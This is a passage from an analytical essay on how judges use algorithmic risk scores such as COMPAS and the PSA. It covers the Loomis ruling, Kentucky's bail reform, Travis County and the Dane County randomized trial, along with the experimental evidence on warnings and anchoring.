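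Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. His expert, David Thompson, testified that COMPAS was not designed for decisions about prison, and that a judge could not tell whether the comparison group came from Wisconsin, New York or California. Judge Horne replied that he had used the scores only to corroborate his other findings and would have imposed the same sentence without them.

### Secrecy, group data and gender

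Loomis argued that using COMPAS violated his right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of a fair procedure. Defendants in Wisconsin are entitled to a sentence based on accurate information, but Northpointe treats its formula as a trade secret, so he could not check how it weighed his answers. The court replied that he had seen the same report as the judge and could have corrected any mistakes in it. The report listed 21 questions and answers about his record, including 12 earlier arrests.

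This answers only half of the objection, because a defendant who confirms that he had 12 arrests still can't tell whether the formula gives them a sensible weight. The court also had little evidence about how well COMPAS worked. A 2007 report for California's prison department had found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending among the state's prisoners. A later study for the same department concluded that COMPAS was reliable, although its violence scale fell short of the conventional standard. Wisconsin had not completed a validation study of its own.

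Loomis also objected that scores built on group data deprived him of an individualized sentence, again raising the problem of group-to-individual inference. The court accepted that letting the score determine a sentence would raise constitutional doubts. It noted that a young, unemployed man with an early first arrest and a history of failing under supervision can get a medium or high violence score without ever having committed a violent offence. But it held that a score considered alongside other facts gives the judge more information about the individual, and it expected judges to use their discretion when the score did not fit. It pointed out that Wisconsin's corrections department predicts its own staff will disagree with an instrument in about 10% of cases.

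His last objection was that COMPAS takes gender into account. The two sides disagreed about how it does so, because the formula is secret. The court reasoned that men reoffend more often than women, so an instrument that ignored gender would give inaccurate scores for both, and it found no proof that Horne had relied on gender. The court did not decide whether the use of gender violated equal protection, the constitutional rule against discrimination, because Loomis had not made that claim.

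### The limits and the five cautions

Loomis lost, but the court restricted what judges may do with the scores. They may not use a score to determine whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. A score may help them assess whether someone can live safely under supervision in the community, but it may not be the determinative factor. They must also give other reasons that support the sentence independently. Every presentence report with COMPAS scores must set out these limits, along with five cautions:

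- Northpointe has invoked trade secrecy to avoid disclosing how COMPAS weighs factors or calculates scores.
- The scores rest on group data, so they can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet completed a validation study for Wisconsin. Such instruments need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change.
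- Northpointe developed COMPAS for corrections decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

The limits are hard to separate in practice. For a man in Loomis's position, a finding that he cannot live safely under supervision is in effect a decision to imprison him. Horne had named the scores among his reasons for ruling out probation, yet the court concluded that he had given them "little or no weight", largely because he had said so. Horne may well have been right, given the shooting and Loomis's long record. But people are poor judges of what influenced them. The pilots who shut down an engine after a false fire message later said that such a message would not be enough to make them do so.

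Chief Justice Patience Roggensack agreed with the result but clarified that judges may "consider" COMPAS and may not "rely" on it, by which she meant depend on it. The distinction is not entirely clear, since a judge who gives a factor any weight must sometimes reach a different decision because of it, and researchers measure that change as reliance. Including the score in the presentence report serves little purpose if it never changes a decision.

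Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who also agreed with the result, wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem. The justices had repeatedly asked both lawyers how it worked and received few answers, yet the court had refused a brief from Northpointe. She would have required every sentencing judge to evaluate the instrument's strengths and weaknesses on the record, which would have let an appeal court see whether the judge had considered them. The majority instead required the report to include the cautions.

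### Testing the warning

The majority predicted that the cautions would enable judges to give the scores the right weight. It quoted law professor Cecelia Klingele's argument that officials who do not know the limits of such tools are likely to misuse them, but it cited no evidence that knowing the limits is enough to prevent misuse.

The prediction will come true only if a judge reads the list, works out how far to discount the score, and decides differently where the discount matters. The cautions do very little to help a judge work out the discount. If nobody has validated COMPAS in Wisconsin, a score there could as easily be too low as too high. A judge warned that COMPAS may overstate the risk posed by minority offenders still does not know by how much, or whether it has done so for the defendant being sentenced.

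Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021), in *Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations*, tested the court's required warnings on 878 Americans with jury experience, who judged fifty past cases with known outcomes. According to a summary by Max Planck Law, a network of research institutes, the warnings changed participants' estimates of the chance of reoffending and their confidence, but not their decisions about bail. The warnings also did not help participants identify which defendants would reoffend within two years. Putting the warnings into plain language made essentially no difference, nor did adding that the machine's predictions were not very accurate.

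In the main version, participants decided once without the prediction and again after seeing it, a design that can itself reduce the influence of the advice. Engel and Grgić-Hlača also tried a version in which participants saw the prediction before making any decision, much as a judge sees the score in a presentence report. The court's warnings had no effect on bail decisions in that version either.

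Telling participants the true outcomes and paying them for correct answers had only a small, statistically weak effect. Adding strong graphical warnings as well produced algorithm aversion. Participants became less likely to follow the machine's advice, but they rejected it more when it was closer to the truth.

Bail in these experiments is a yes-or-no decision, so a participant's risk estimate can change without changing her decision. Suppose she jails anyone whose risk she puts above 50%. If the warning lowers her estimate for one defendant from 75% to 65%, she still jails him.

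### How much there was to correct

The scores may also have had little influence for the warnings to reduce. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019) measured how far people follow such a tool. They used cases from Broward County, Florida, collected for *Machine Bias*, ProPublica's investigation of risk scores. Its reporters had obtained the COMPAS scores of more than 7,000 people arrested there in 2013 and 2014 and checked who faced new charges within two years. The researchers used these data to build a simple substitute for COMPAS that was right about 68% of the time, close to COMPAS's own accuracy.

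Each of 103 participants read short descriptions of fifty defendants, which gave the defendant's sex, age, charge, the seriousness of the charge, and earlier offences. They predicted whether each defendant would reoffend, saw the tool's prediction, and answered again. They changed their answer in 390 of 5,150 cases, or 7.6%, switching to the tool's answer in 340 of those cases and away from it in 50.

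Participants already agreed with the tool 71.7% of the time before seeing its advice, and 77.3% of the time afterward. By Guo and colleagues' measure, they relied on the tool in 340 of 1,458 initial disagreements, or 23%. Their accuracy rose only from 60.2% to 61.6%, and they would have been more accurate if they had copied the tool every time.

Changes towards "will not reoffend" outnumbered changes the other way by 260 to 130. The paper concludes that lenient advice has the stronger effect, but its own counts suggest otherwise. In 1,149 of the 1,458 disagreements, the participant had predicted a new crime and the tool had not, so lenient advice had far more chances to change a prediction. On balance, lenient advice removed 18% of those disagreements, while harsh advice removed 26% of the other 309.

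Grgić-Hlača and colleagues then tried to make people use the advice more. Neither revealing the true outcome after every case nor paying people for correct predictions affected how often they changed their answers. Paying them to agree with the tool raised the rate of changes from about 8% to between 14% and 16%. These groups had only about 20 members each, but the result fits McLaughlin and Spiess's idea that people follow a recommendation when they stand to lose something by departing from it.

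Everyone in these experiments knew that the tool was right only 68% of the time. The Wisconsin cautions don't include a figure like this, and some participants may have taken it as a hint to ignore the advice. The participants had also committed to an answer before seeing the advice.

A score can influence people much more when they see it before forming a view. In another experiment with Broward defendants, researchers lowered the real COMPAS scores by 3 points for one group of participants and raised them by 3 for another, within the limits of the scale. Participants then gave their own risk scores for the same forty defendants. These averaged 3.88 in the group shown lowered scores and 5.96 in the group shown raised scores. On average, about 57% of the gap between the two displayed scores carried over into the participants' own scores. This is a large anchoring effect, although a rating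 on the same scale as the displayed score is probably easier to shift than a decision to jail someone.

The same researchers had already tested part of the Wisconsin warning on 225 online workers in three equal groups. One group saw only descriptions of the defendants, another also saw the COMPAS scores, and a third saw the scores with the caution about minority offenders. Their predictions were right in 54.2%, 51.0% and 53.5% of cases respectively, and neither the score nor the caution made a statistically significant difference. COMPAS alone was right in 65% of cases. Asked how they had used the scores, no participants mentioned the caution. However, the test covered only one of the court's five cautions, and it measured accuracy, which could stay the same even if a warning made people follow a score less.

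Warnings about accuracy also leave out the possibility that a score may change how much weight judges give to risk. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen ran a controlled experiment on how people use risk scores in pretrial release decisions. *Unexpected Consequences of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, a talk about their joint work at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, reports that participants who saw risk scores showed additional bias and became more averse to risk. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2020) explain that many official decisions have to balance reducing risk against other goals, so even a perfectly accurate score can make those decisions worse if it leads officials to care more about risk and less about everything else.

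Sentencing serves to punish, deter and rehabilitate, as well as to manage the risk of reoffending. The Wisconsin court recognized this when it called COMPAS a poor fit for setting the length of a sentence. Its cautions warn judges that the score may be wrong, but they don't mention that seeing the score may change how judges weigh these purposes.

### From lay people to judges

Unlike these participants, judges read whole files, hear lawyers argue and may see the same instrument for years, which could make them rely on its scores more or less. If they discount algorithms as heavily as Logg and colleagues' professional forecasters did, there is even less over-reliance for a warning to correct. But expertise does not eliminate anchoring. Englich, Mussweiler and Strack had legal professionals throw loaded dice before sentencing a shoplifter, and the average sentence was five months after a low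 throw and eight months after a high one.

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues chose not to study judges because judges have different experience with such tools, which would have made the effect of the advice hard to isolate. That is a good reason, but it means the study doesn't show how judges would have responded. The study also included fewer jurors than intended. The researchers recruited people who had reported jury service, but only about three quarters of them confirmed it when asked again.

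The task in these experiments matters at least as much as who took part. Participants predicted crimes or decided on bail, whereas the Wisconsin Supreme Court wrote its warning for sentencing. A judge who becomes slightly less sure of a defendant's risk can take a few months off a prison term, so a change in the estimate that would not alter a bail decision could still alter a sentence. The warning may also help a defence lawyer, who can quote it at the hearing, but none of these experiments included a defence lawyer.

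The experiments with laypeople therefore give good reason to doubt that written cautions alone will change yes-or-no decisions, but they are much weaker evidence for any claim about the length of sentences. They also provide little evidence about training, which can give people practice with a tool's mistakes.

### COMPAS in actual courts

Records of real sentences suggest that COMPAS has had more influence than one would expect from the lay experiments. In *Algorithms in Judges' Hands*, Bahl, Topaz and colleagues compared more than ten thousand Broward County court records from before and after the county adopted COMPAS. People rated low risk were much less likely to be locked up than comparable people before the change, and those rated high risk were much more likely. Confinement fell overall for both Black and white defendants, but the gap between them widened because their scores differed.

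These are associations, and other things may have changed in Broward over the same period. The result also depends on how well the statistical model identifies comparable people. If the effect is real, judges there used the scores to decide whom to lock up, which the Wisconsin court had prohibited, although its ruling did not bind Florida judges.

The evidence from Wisconsin itself is limited. In a student thesis, *Artificial Intelligence and Recidivism*, Loudermilk Bhatia (2024) analysed data from the state's corrections department and found that COMPAS risk levels may not correspond to sentence length. Loudermilk Bhatia takes this as a sign that judges depart from the scores. They might, but sentence length depends heavily on the crime. The same mismatch would also appear if judges obeyed the *Loomis* limits, or if they used the score to choose between prison and probation but not to set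 the term.

Departing from a score does not necessarily improve a decision. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied bail judges who used a different algorithm and often overrode it. When they overrode it, 90% of the judges performed worse than the algorithm. A warning that only makes judges more sceptical could therefore make their decisions worse, as the graphical warnings did with lay people.

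More specific information might work better. Engel and colleagues calculated what would happen if a judge followed COMPAS mechanically at different cut-offs, using a test sample of 1,440 Broward defendants, 514 of whom reoffended within two years. The last row and the totals below follow from their figures.

| The judge jails | Jailed but did not reoffend | Released and reoffended | Total errors |
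|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who scores 4 or more | 577 | 73 | 650 |
| Everyone who scores 7 or more | 239 | 275 | 514 |
| Nobody | 0 | 514 | 514 |

With a cut-off of 7, the judge makes the same number of errors as one who ignores COMPAS and releases everybody, but the errors affect different people. With a cut-off of 4, more than half of the people jailed would not have reoffended. The sample does not show what judges did. The counts are also imperfect, because the two-year period for defendants who went to jail began only after their release.

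Engel and colleagues describe the software's tendency towards needless detention as a bias against defendants. Northpointe could reply that it leaves the cut-off to the user, and a legislature might accept many needless detentions to prevent one serious crime. But a judge who sees only a score and a label cannot know how many needless detentions a given cut-off involves, and the number is not in any of the five cautions. It is uncertain whether judges would act on that number, since Engel and Grgić-Hlača's participants did not change their bail decisions when they learned that the predictions had low accuracy.

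## Kentucky: a bail law that made the score the default

Five years before the Wisconsin Supreme Court tried to keep risk scores from determining sentences, Kentucky's legislature sought to have a score decide most bail cases unless a judge objected. House Bill 463, which took effect on 8 June 2011, recommended that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money. Kentucky had already been scoring defendants for years and kept the same formula under the new law, so researchers could study the effect of the recommendation separately from that of the score.

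### What the law changed

A bail decision sets the conditions on which an arrested person can leave jail before trial. Judges often require money, and people who can't pay stay in jail. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes one such case. Police in Fayette County, Kentucky, arrested Keith White in 2018 on drug, gun and traffic charges. The judge set bail at $7,500, which White could not pay, and he spent 83 days in jail before his trial.

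Kentucky judges usually make bail decisions by phone. During the years researchers have studied most closely, an officer of the state's pretrial service interviewed the defendant, worked out a score, and called a judge within 24 hours of booking. The judge decided in a few minutes, without the defendant on the line. The score came from the Kentucky Pretrial Risk Assessment, a checklist of twelve yes-or-no questions meant to predict whether a defendant would miss court or be rearrested. Totals ran from 0 to 24. Officers called 0 to 5 "low", 6 to 13 "moderate" and 14 or more "high", and told the judge the category but not the points.

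Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, reproduces the checklist. A man with another case pending (7 points), an earlier misdemeanour conviction (2), a missed court date (2) and a history of drug abuse (2) has 13 points and is rated a moderate risk. If he also had no steady means of support, he would get one more point and be rated a high risk.

Before House Bill 463, officers could leave the risk category out of their call to the judge. The law required them to include it, along with a recommendation to release the defendant without money bail if the category was low or moderate. High-risk defendants got no recommendation either way. A judge who wanted to set money bail for a low- or moderate-risk defendant had to give a reason, but a few words to the officer, such as "flight risk", were enough.

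About 90% of cases fell into the low and moderate categories, but judges had been releasing only 31% of those defendants without requiring money bail. According to Albright, a recommendation that matched the judges' existing practice would have covered only scores below 4. The legislature set the cutoff at 14 because it wanted fewer people in jail.

### A large change that faded

Law professor Megan Stevenson published an early evaluation of the reform, *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), which used records of more than a million Kentucky criminal cases to compare bail decisions and their results before and after the law. In the first months, the share of defendants released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points, according to The Intercept (2020), and by more among those at low or moderate risk.

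The share of defendants who left jail before trial rose much less, because a defendant who would have paid $500 bail would leave jail whether or not the judge required it. Missed court dates and pretrial crime also increased.

By the start of 2016, more than half of the initial rise had disappeared. Stevenson told The Intercept that judges were going back to "their prior ways". Kentucky had also replaced its checklist with the Public Safety Assessment in July 2013, so judges were later responding to a different instrument.

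Kentucky's judges often overrode the recommendation even while the law's effect was strong, so for them as a group the score was not a de facto decision. Albright estimates that the law raised release without money bail among low- and moderate-risk defendants by about 15 percentage points, from 31%. Judges still demanded money in roughly half of the cases where the legislature had advised against it.

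The score may have been a default for some judges. Stevenson and Doleac (2018), in a brief that also covers Virginia, where sentencing judges use a risk score, found very large differences in how judges responded to scores. A moderate score could strongly influence one judge's decision and have almost no effect on another's.

White defendants gained more from the law than Black defendants, largely because judges in rural, mostly white counties relaxed their bail practices more than judges in the cities. Once Stevenson accounted for these regional trends, the law had no effect on racial disparities in pretrial detention. Albright (2023), an earlier version of Albright's 2025 paper, reports that the recommendations widened the gap between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores. These results can both be true because Stevenson measured who stayed in jail, while Albright measured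 whether judges set money bail. The 2025 version omits the racial analysis, so Albright's finding on race deserves less weight than the main estimates.

One of House Bill 463's other provisions also complicates comparisons of bail before and after June 2011. It required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences, so the mix of people who reached jail after the law was somewhat different.

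### Separating the recommendation from the score

Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, removed the offences affected by the citation rule and kept only the first bail decision in each case. This left about 131,000 cases from 18 March 2011 to 30 June 2013, when the formula for the score did not change. The court data contained only the risk categories, so Albright reconstructed each defendant's points from the answers and could then identify who had only just qualified for the recommendation.

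After the law took effect, a score of 13 points led to a recommendation of release but a score of 14 did not, although the predicted risks were nearly the same. Defendants with 14 points had a 16% chance of release without money bail. The chance was 12.7 percentage points higher on the moderate-risk side of the cut-off.

The recommendation explains only part of this gap. The judge also heard "moderate" for one defendant and "high" for the other, and defendants just above the cut-off were more likely to have an earlier felony conviction (about 60% against 40%). Both differences existed before June 2011, when there was no recommendation, so Albright measured the gap at the same cut-off in that earlier period, found 6.5 points, and subtracted it. The remaining 6.2 points are the estimated effect of the recommendation, an increase of about 40% on the 16%.

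The subtraction assumes that judges heard the categories as often before the law as after it. If officers sometimes left them out before the law, the earlier gap would be too small and the estimate too big. Albright checked this at the cut-off between low and moderate risk. Defendants on both sides of it received the same recommendation after the law and none before it, so a change in the gap there would suggest that judges had started hearing the categories more often.

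| Gap in release without money | Before the law | After the law | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between 13 and 14 points (recommendation on one side only after the law) | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | 6.2 points |
| Between 5 and 6 points (same recommendation on both sides) | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | 2.0 points |

The earlier gap in the second row is 80% of the later one, which suggests that judges had used the categories in about 80% of cases before the law. The 6.2 points therefore include a fifth of the effect of hearing "moderate" instead of "high". If *L* is that effect in percentage points, the effect of the recommendation alone is

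*R* = 6.2 − 0.2 × *L*

Albright can't measure *L* directly but can put bounds on it. If the category caused the whole earlier gap of 6.5 percentage points, and judges used the category 80% of the time, *L* would be 6.5 / 0.8, or 8.1. If the category had no effect, *L* would be 0. The recommendation therefore raised the rate of release without money bail by 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points, or roughly 30–40%.

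This range understates the uncertainty because it allows for not knowing *L* but treats the other figures as exact. The period before the law lasted less than three months, so the earlier gaps are noisy, and the 2-point difference in the second row is not statistically significant.

Another comparison in the paper makes the result harder to dismiss. Among defendants who faced only misdemeanour charges and had no risk points, release without money bail rose too, by about 15 percentage points from 66%. The "low" label gave judges no new information about these defendants, because a short phone call had already made their low risk obvious.

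### Cover for the judge

Albright's explanation is that a recommendation gives judges political cover. Albright told McKay that if a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, some of the blame may now fall on the legislature instead of the judge.

Albright's model assumes that judges care about damage to their reputations. A judge who asks for money risks being blamed for jailing someone who can't pay, while a judge who doesn't ask risks being blamed if the defendant misses court or offends. Suppose the judge counts the first kind of damage as 1 and the second as 4, and there is a 60% chance that the defendant can't pay. The expected damage from asking for money is 0.6. The expected damage from release is 4 times the probability of misconduct, so the judge will ask for money whenever that probability is above 15%. If a recommendation lowers the damage from a failed release from 4 to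 3, the threshold rises to 20%. A defendant with an 18% risk is then released without being asked for money, although the judge thinks he is as dangerous as before.

McLaughlin and Spiess's model describes the same effect in reverse, with a judge who is penalized for releasing someone against advice. Albright cites a Milwaukee case in which a district attorney faced calls for removal after a man released on low bail went on to kill. Critics argued, among other things, that the bail did not fit his risk assessment.

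Albright's results are strong evidence that the recommendation did more than inform Kentucky judges about risk, because most of them already knew the risk category and information alone should have changed little. The results are weaker evidence that judges followed the recommendation for political cover. Judges may have thought they ought to do what the legislature asked, or found it easier to agree than to give a reason. Political cover also doesn't readily explain why the effect faded while the law remained in force, unless judges came to think that following the recommendation protected them less than they had hoped.

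Evidence from elections supports the broader idea that judges respond to blame. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024) reports that judges up for re-election in competitive partisan contests became much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and pretrial misconduct barely changed. An approaching election makes a mistaken release more damaging to the judge without making the score more informative, though judges might have become harsher towards such defendants without any score. Esthappan's *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), based on interviews in four large American courts, also describes judges as using scores strategically.

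None of this requires automation bias. A judge who wants protection from blame can weigh all the other information, estimate the risk correctly and still change the decision.

A judge who followed the score was deferring partly to the legislature, because the checklist produced the number but elected politicians decided that 13 points should mean release. A judge who gives weight to the legislature's view of how many people should be in jail is arguably doing the job properly, as long as the judge still listens for facts that make the case an exception.

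The Kentucky data don't show whether judges did listen, because nobody recorded what they and the officers discussed in each case. Albright listened to eight sample calls that the pretrial service had put online by 2019. The calls covered the defendant's name and age, the risk information, the charges and a description of the incident taken from the police report. Even a conscientious judge who hears only that has little to weigh against the risk category.

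### Travis County, Texas

Kentucky could be unusual, since few places have written a score's recommendation into a statute. Travis County, which includes Austin, introduced risk scores without such a statute. It scored nobody until 14 January 2013, when it began scoring more than three quarters of the people booked into its jail. The instrument, a pretrial tool from Ohio, used age, missed court dates, earlier time in jail, work, housing and drug abuse. Pretrial officers often added their own recommendation, which they passed to the judge if they favoured release.

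*The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, 2025) compared defendants booked just before that date with those booked just after it. The county had not announced the date, so people could hardly have timed their arrests around it, and the two groups should have differed only in whether they got a score. Release without payment rose by 6.5% and pretrial detention fell by 8.5%, but neither effect lasted more than two months. Violent crime before trial did not increase, though there were some signs that non-violent crime did.

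In the 2018 working paper, Sloan and colleagues found that poor defendants accounted for most of the change, as expected from a reform that lets people leave jail without paying. They also mention a survey in which 70% of Texas judges supported or did not oppose pretrial risk assessment, so outright hostility to scores seems unlikely to explain why the effect vanished so quickly.

The Texas figures are percentage changes, so they are not directly comparable with Kentucky's 13 percentage points. The study also can't separate the effect of the score from that of the officer's recommendation, because both were introduced on the same day. The fading is less certain than the initial jump, because other things in the county are more likely to have changed as time passed. A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, avoided that problem by assigning scores at random.

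Even so, judges in both places moved towards release at first and then drifted back. This fits Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's conclusion that such tools have had modest effects on judges so far. In *No Money Bail, No Problems?* (2025), Albright studied a Kentucky state program that automatically released people arrested for low-level offences, without bail or a judge's decision. The program cut their total hours in detention by 43%. Missed court appearances rose by 3.3 percentage points, while rearrests before trial rose by 0.7 points, too little to distinguish from chance.

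## Dane County: a randomized trial of bail scores

Dane County, Wisconsin, which includes the state capital, Madison, agreed to an experiment. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the official who set bail received a risk assessment in about half of cases, chosen in effect at random. In Kentucky and Travis County, by contrast, researchers had to compare bail decisions before and after a reform, and other things changed in the meantime. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* presents the Dane County experiment as the first real-world randomized trial of how algorithmic risk scores affect judges' decisions in criminal justice.

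### The Public Safety Assessment

The county used the PSA, which had replaced Kentucky's checklist in 2013. Arnold Ventures, the foundation that paid for its development, wanted an instrument that would work anywhere in the United States without an interview. Court staff can complete it from records. It has nine factors:

- age at arrest
- whether the current charge is for a violent offence
- whether another charge was already pending
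- earlier misdemeanour convictions
- earlier felony convictions
- earlier convictions for violence
- missed court dates in the past two years
- missed court dates before that
- earlier sentences to jail or prison

The factors do not include race or gender. Different combinations of them produce two scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new offence, and a yes-or-no flag for a new violent offence.

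The recommendation comes from a separate matrix, the Decision Making Framework, which combines the scores and the flag with the charges, state law, local resources and local views about how much risk is acceptable. Each jurisdiction draws up its own matrix, so someone with the same scores could get a different recommendation in another county. Dane County's matrix had four possible recommendations, from release on a signature bond to cash bail with the strictest conditions, and also included a proposed level of supervision.

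A signature bond costs the defendant nothing up front. He promises to pay a stated sum if he misses court or breaks another term of the bond, and Dane County rarely collected it. With cash bail, he stays in jail until he deposits the money, and Wisconsin has no commercial bail bondsmen to post it for him.

### Odd and even case numbers

On weekday afternoons, in a courtroom attached to the jail, a court commissioner (a judicial officer who handles first hearings) saw 20 to 40 people, usually for three to seven minutes each. He had a police officer's sworn account of each incident and heard from a prosecutor and a public defender.

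Court staff calculated the PSA for every defendant. In even-numbered cases, they gave the commissioner and both lawyers a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the criminal record used to calculate them. In odd-numbered cases, the software prevented them from printing one. A clerk assigned the numbers in sequence, so nobody could choose which group a case went into.

The trial therefore tested the effect of the whole printout rather than the scores alone. The printout sometimes contained a fuller criminal record than the prosecutor's file, and the trial cannot separate the effect of that record from the effect of the scores or the recommendation. In Kentucky, Albright could at least isolate the effect of the recommendation.

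Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*, report that one commissioner, Jason Hanson, heard the overwhelming majority of the cases. He told them that he looked first at the score for missing court and the missed dates behind it. This fit Wisconsin law, which limits the amount of bail to what is necessary to make the defendant appear. Next he checked for a pending case, which the prosecutor did not always know about, and then read the score for new offences. He paid little attention to the violence flag, which he thought too coarse, or to the recommendation, which he suspected reflected a debate about community standards more than evidence.

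Even so, he asked prosecutors who departed from the recommendation to explain why. If a hearing was about to end without anyone mentioning the printout, a staff member would often bring it up. The court did this without a statute like Kentucky's, which made the recommendation the default.

### What the printout changed

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 cases from the first year. They kept only each person's first arrest, so that a printout the commissioner saw at one hearing would not affect his decision at the same person's next hearing. The table compares his decisions with the recommendations, including the ones he was not shown.

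| | Without the printout | With the printout |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond recommended and given | 510 | 543 |
| Signature bond recommended, cash bail set | 89 | 70 |
| Cash bail recommended and set | 149 | 173 |
| Cash bail recommended, signature bond given | 195 | 162 |
| Total | 943 | 948 |
| **Agreement rate** | **69.9%** | **75.5%** |

The commissioner's decisions matched the PSA's recommendation in 70% of cases when the commissioner had not seen it. Seeing the recommendation raised that rate by 5.6 percentage points, with a margin of error from about 2 to 10 points. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report 70% as the rate at which judges followed the PSA when they had it, but according to the counts, that was the rate of agreement without it.

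By Guo and colleagues' measure, the judge switched to the recommendation in at least 19% of the cases where he would otherwise have disagreed with it (5.6 out of 30.1). The true share could be higher, because the trial measures only the net change. But he often decided against the recommendation, giving a signature bond almost half of the time when the printout recommended cash bail.

The printout moved his decisions toward the matrix's recommendations. When the matrix recommended cash bail, the share of people who got it rose from 43% to 52%. When it recommended a signature bond, the share who had to post cash fell from 15% to 11%. These changes almost exactly cancelled out. About 25% of people had to post cash whether or not he saw the printout, so the total alone doesn't show the printout's effect.

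Greiner and colleagues' figures for all 2,262 arrests in the first year show the same pattern. This table shows the share of people who received a signature bond, by score for new offences.

| Score | Without the printout | With the printout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 89% |
| 2 | 86% | 92% |
| 3 | 79% | 87% |
| 4 | 72% | 65% |
| 5 | 56% | 46% |
| 6 | 41% | 25% |

Even without seeing a score, the commissioner was much tougher on people with high scores, because he knew much of the history the scores were based on. The printout widened the gap between how he treated people with high and low scores. It also reduced the variation in the type and amount of bail he set.

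*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the final results, which cover all 30 months. The printout still moved decisions modestly towards the recommendations, but it did not significantly change the rate of new offences, which followed in 28% of the cases with a printout and 27% of those without. Missed court dates, violent offences, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly either.

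Hanson called the PSA the best tool he had and believed that it improved his decisions. Before the researchers had results to share, they asked him what he would say if it made no difference to any of these outcomes, and he replied, "I'd be astonished."

### Counting mistakes that nobody can see

Equal rates of reoffending do not prove that the decisions were equally good. The commissioner could have set cash bail more often in one group than in the other for people who would have behaved well on a signature bond, and the records never show such mistakes.

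Ben-Michael and colleagues get around this with the random assignment. The two groups should contain the same share of people who would behave well on a signature bond, although nobody knows what that share is. Each of these people either gets a signature bond, and is counted, or has to find cash unnecessarily, and is not. If the printout raises the visible share by a point, it must lower the invisible one by a point:

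change in needless cash bail = −(change in people who got a signature bond and behaved well)

*Experimental Evaluation* reports that when judges did not have the printout, 494 of 943 people (52.4%) received a signature bond and had no new arrest or citation. When judges had it, 503 of 948 did (53.1%). Needless cash bail therefore fell by 0.7 points, though nobody can tell what level it fell from. The share who received a signature bond and had a new arrest or citation fell from 22.4% to 21.3%. Together, the two kinds of mistake fell by about 1.7 points.

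That is well within the range of chance. Ben-Michael and colleagues, using slightly updated data, found no statistically significant change in mistakes about missed court dates, new offences or new violent offences. They describe their estimates as relatively precise, but with groups of this size, a simple comparison of the counts has a margin of error of roughly 7 points either way, before any adjustment for differences between defendants. If the printout changed about 6 decisions in 100, the improvement would have been hard to tell from chance even if every change had corrected a mistake. The first-year data are good evidence that the printout did not greatly change the quality of decisions, but most of the few changes could still have been for the better, or for the worse.

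The method also assumes that the printout could affect a defendant's behaviour only through the bail decision. Greiner and colleagues' description of the county casts some doubt on this. The pretrial office normally used the level of supervision that the matrix proposed if a case had a printout, and otherwise staff used their own judgment. Some defendants may therefore have behaved differently because of how closely the county supervised them rather than because of their bail.

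### The instrument without the commissioner

No court in the trial let the PSA decide alone, so its performance can only be estimated within limits. Only the cases where the PSA and the commissioner disagreed affect the comparison between them. In the 943 cases without a printout, 195 people received a signature bond against the recommendation. If 15 of them (an invented figure) were later arrested for a violent offence, following the matrix would have avoided 15 mistakes and created 180 new ones, a net increase of 165.

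In the other 89 disagreements, the commissioner set cash bail where the matrix recommended a signature bond, and nobody knows how those people would have behaved on one. If all of them would have been harmless, following the matrix would have corrected 89 of his mistakes but still produced 76 more than he made overall. If all of them would have been violent, it would have produced 254 more. The true figure is somewhere between the two, so in this example the matrix does worse than the commissioner under any assumption. Ben-Michael and colleagues narrow such ranges further by using both halves of the trial.

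They found that following the recommendations alone would have produced significantly more mistakes about violent offences than the commissioner made, and more needless cash bail whichever outcome they looked at. Llama 3, a language model from 2024, was also too harsh when they gave it the PSA's inputs and asked it to decide.

Much of the difference in mistakes comes from how readily the county's matrix recommended cash bail, so it doesn't show that the commissioner was better at predicting violence. The matrix recommended cash bail for 36% of defendants, and the commissioner set it for 25%. Only about 5% of defendants were arrested for a new violent offence, so any rule that requires cash from many people will make many mistakes if every needless requirement counts as one. The same scores with a more lenient matrix might have done much better.

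Whether the commissioner's unaided decisions are better than the matrix's recommendations also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. According to Ben-Michael and colleagues, the commissioner's decisions are preferable if one needless cash bail is at least 0.35 times as bad as one violent offence by someone released on a signature bond. Many people would put the ratio far lower, and for them the data do not show which is better. For missed court dates, the commissioner's decisions are clearly preferable only if a needless cash bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed date.

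### Why nothing happened afterwards

Danser and colleagues offer two explanations, which they call guesses, for why the PSA did not affect outcomes. One is that it did not distinguish risk well in Dane County. Among people who spent at least a day out of jail before their case ended, those scored as high risk for missing court missed it only modestly more often than those scored as low risk, and the other scores performed similarly.

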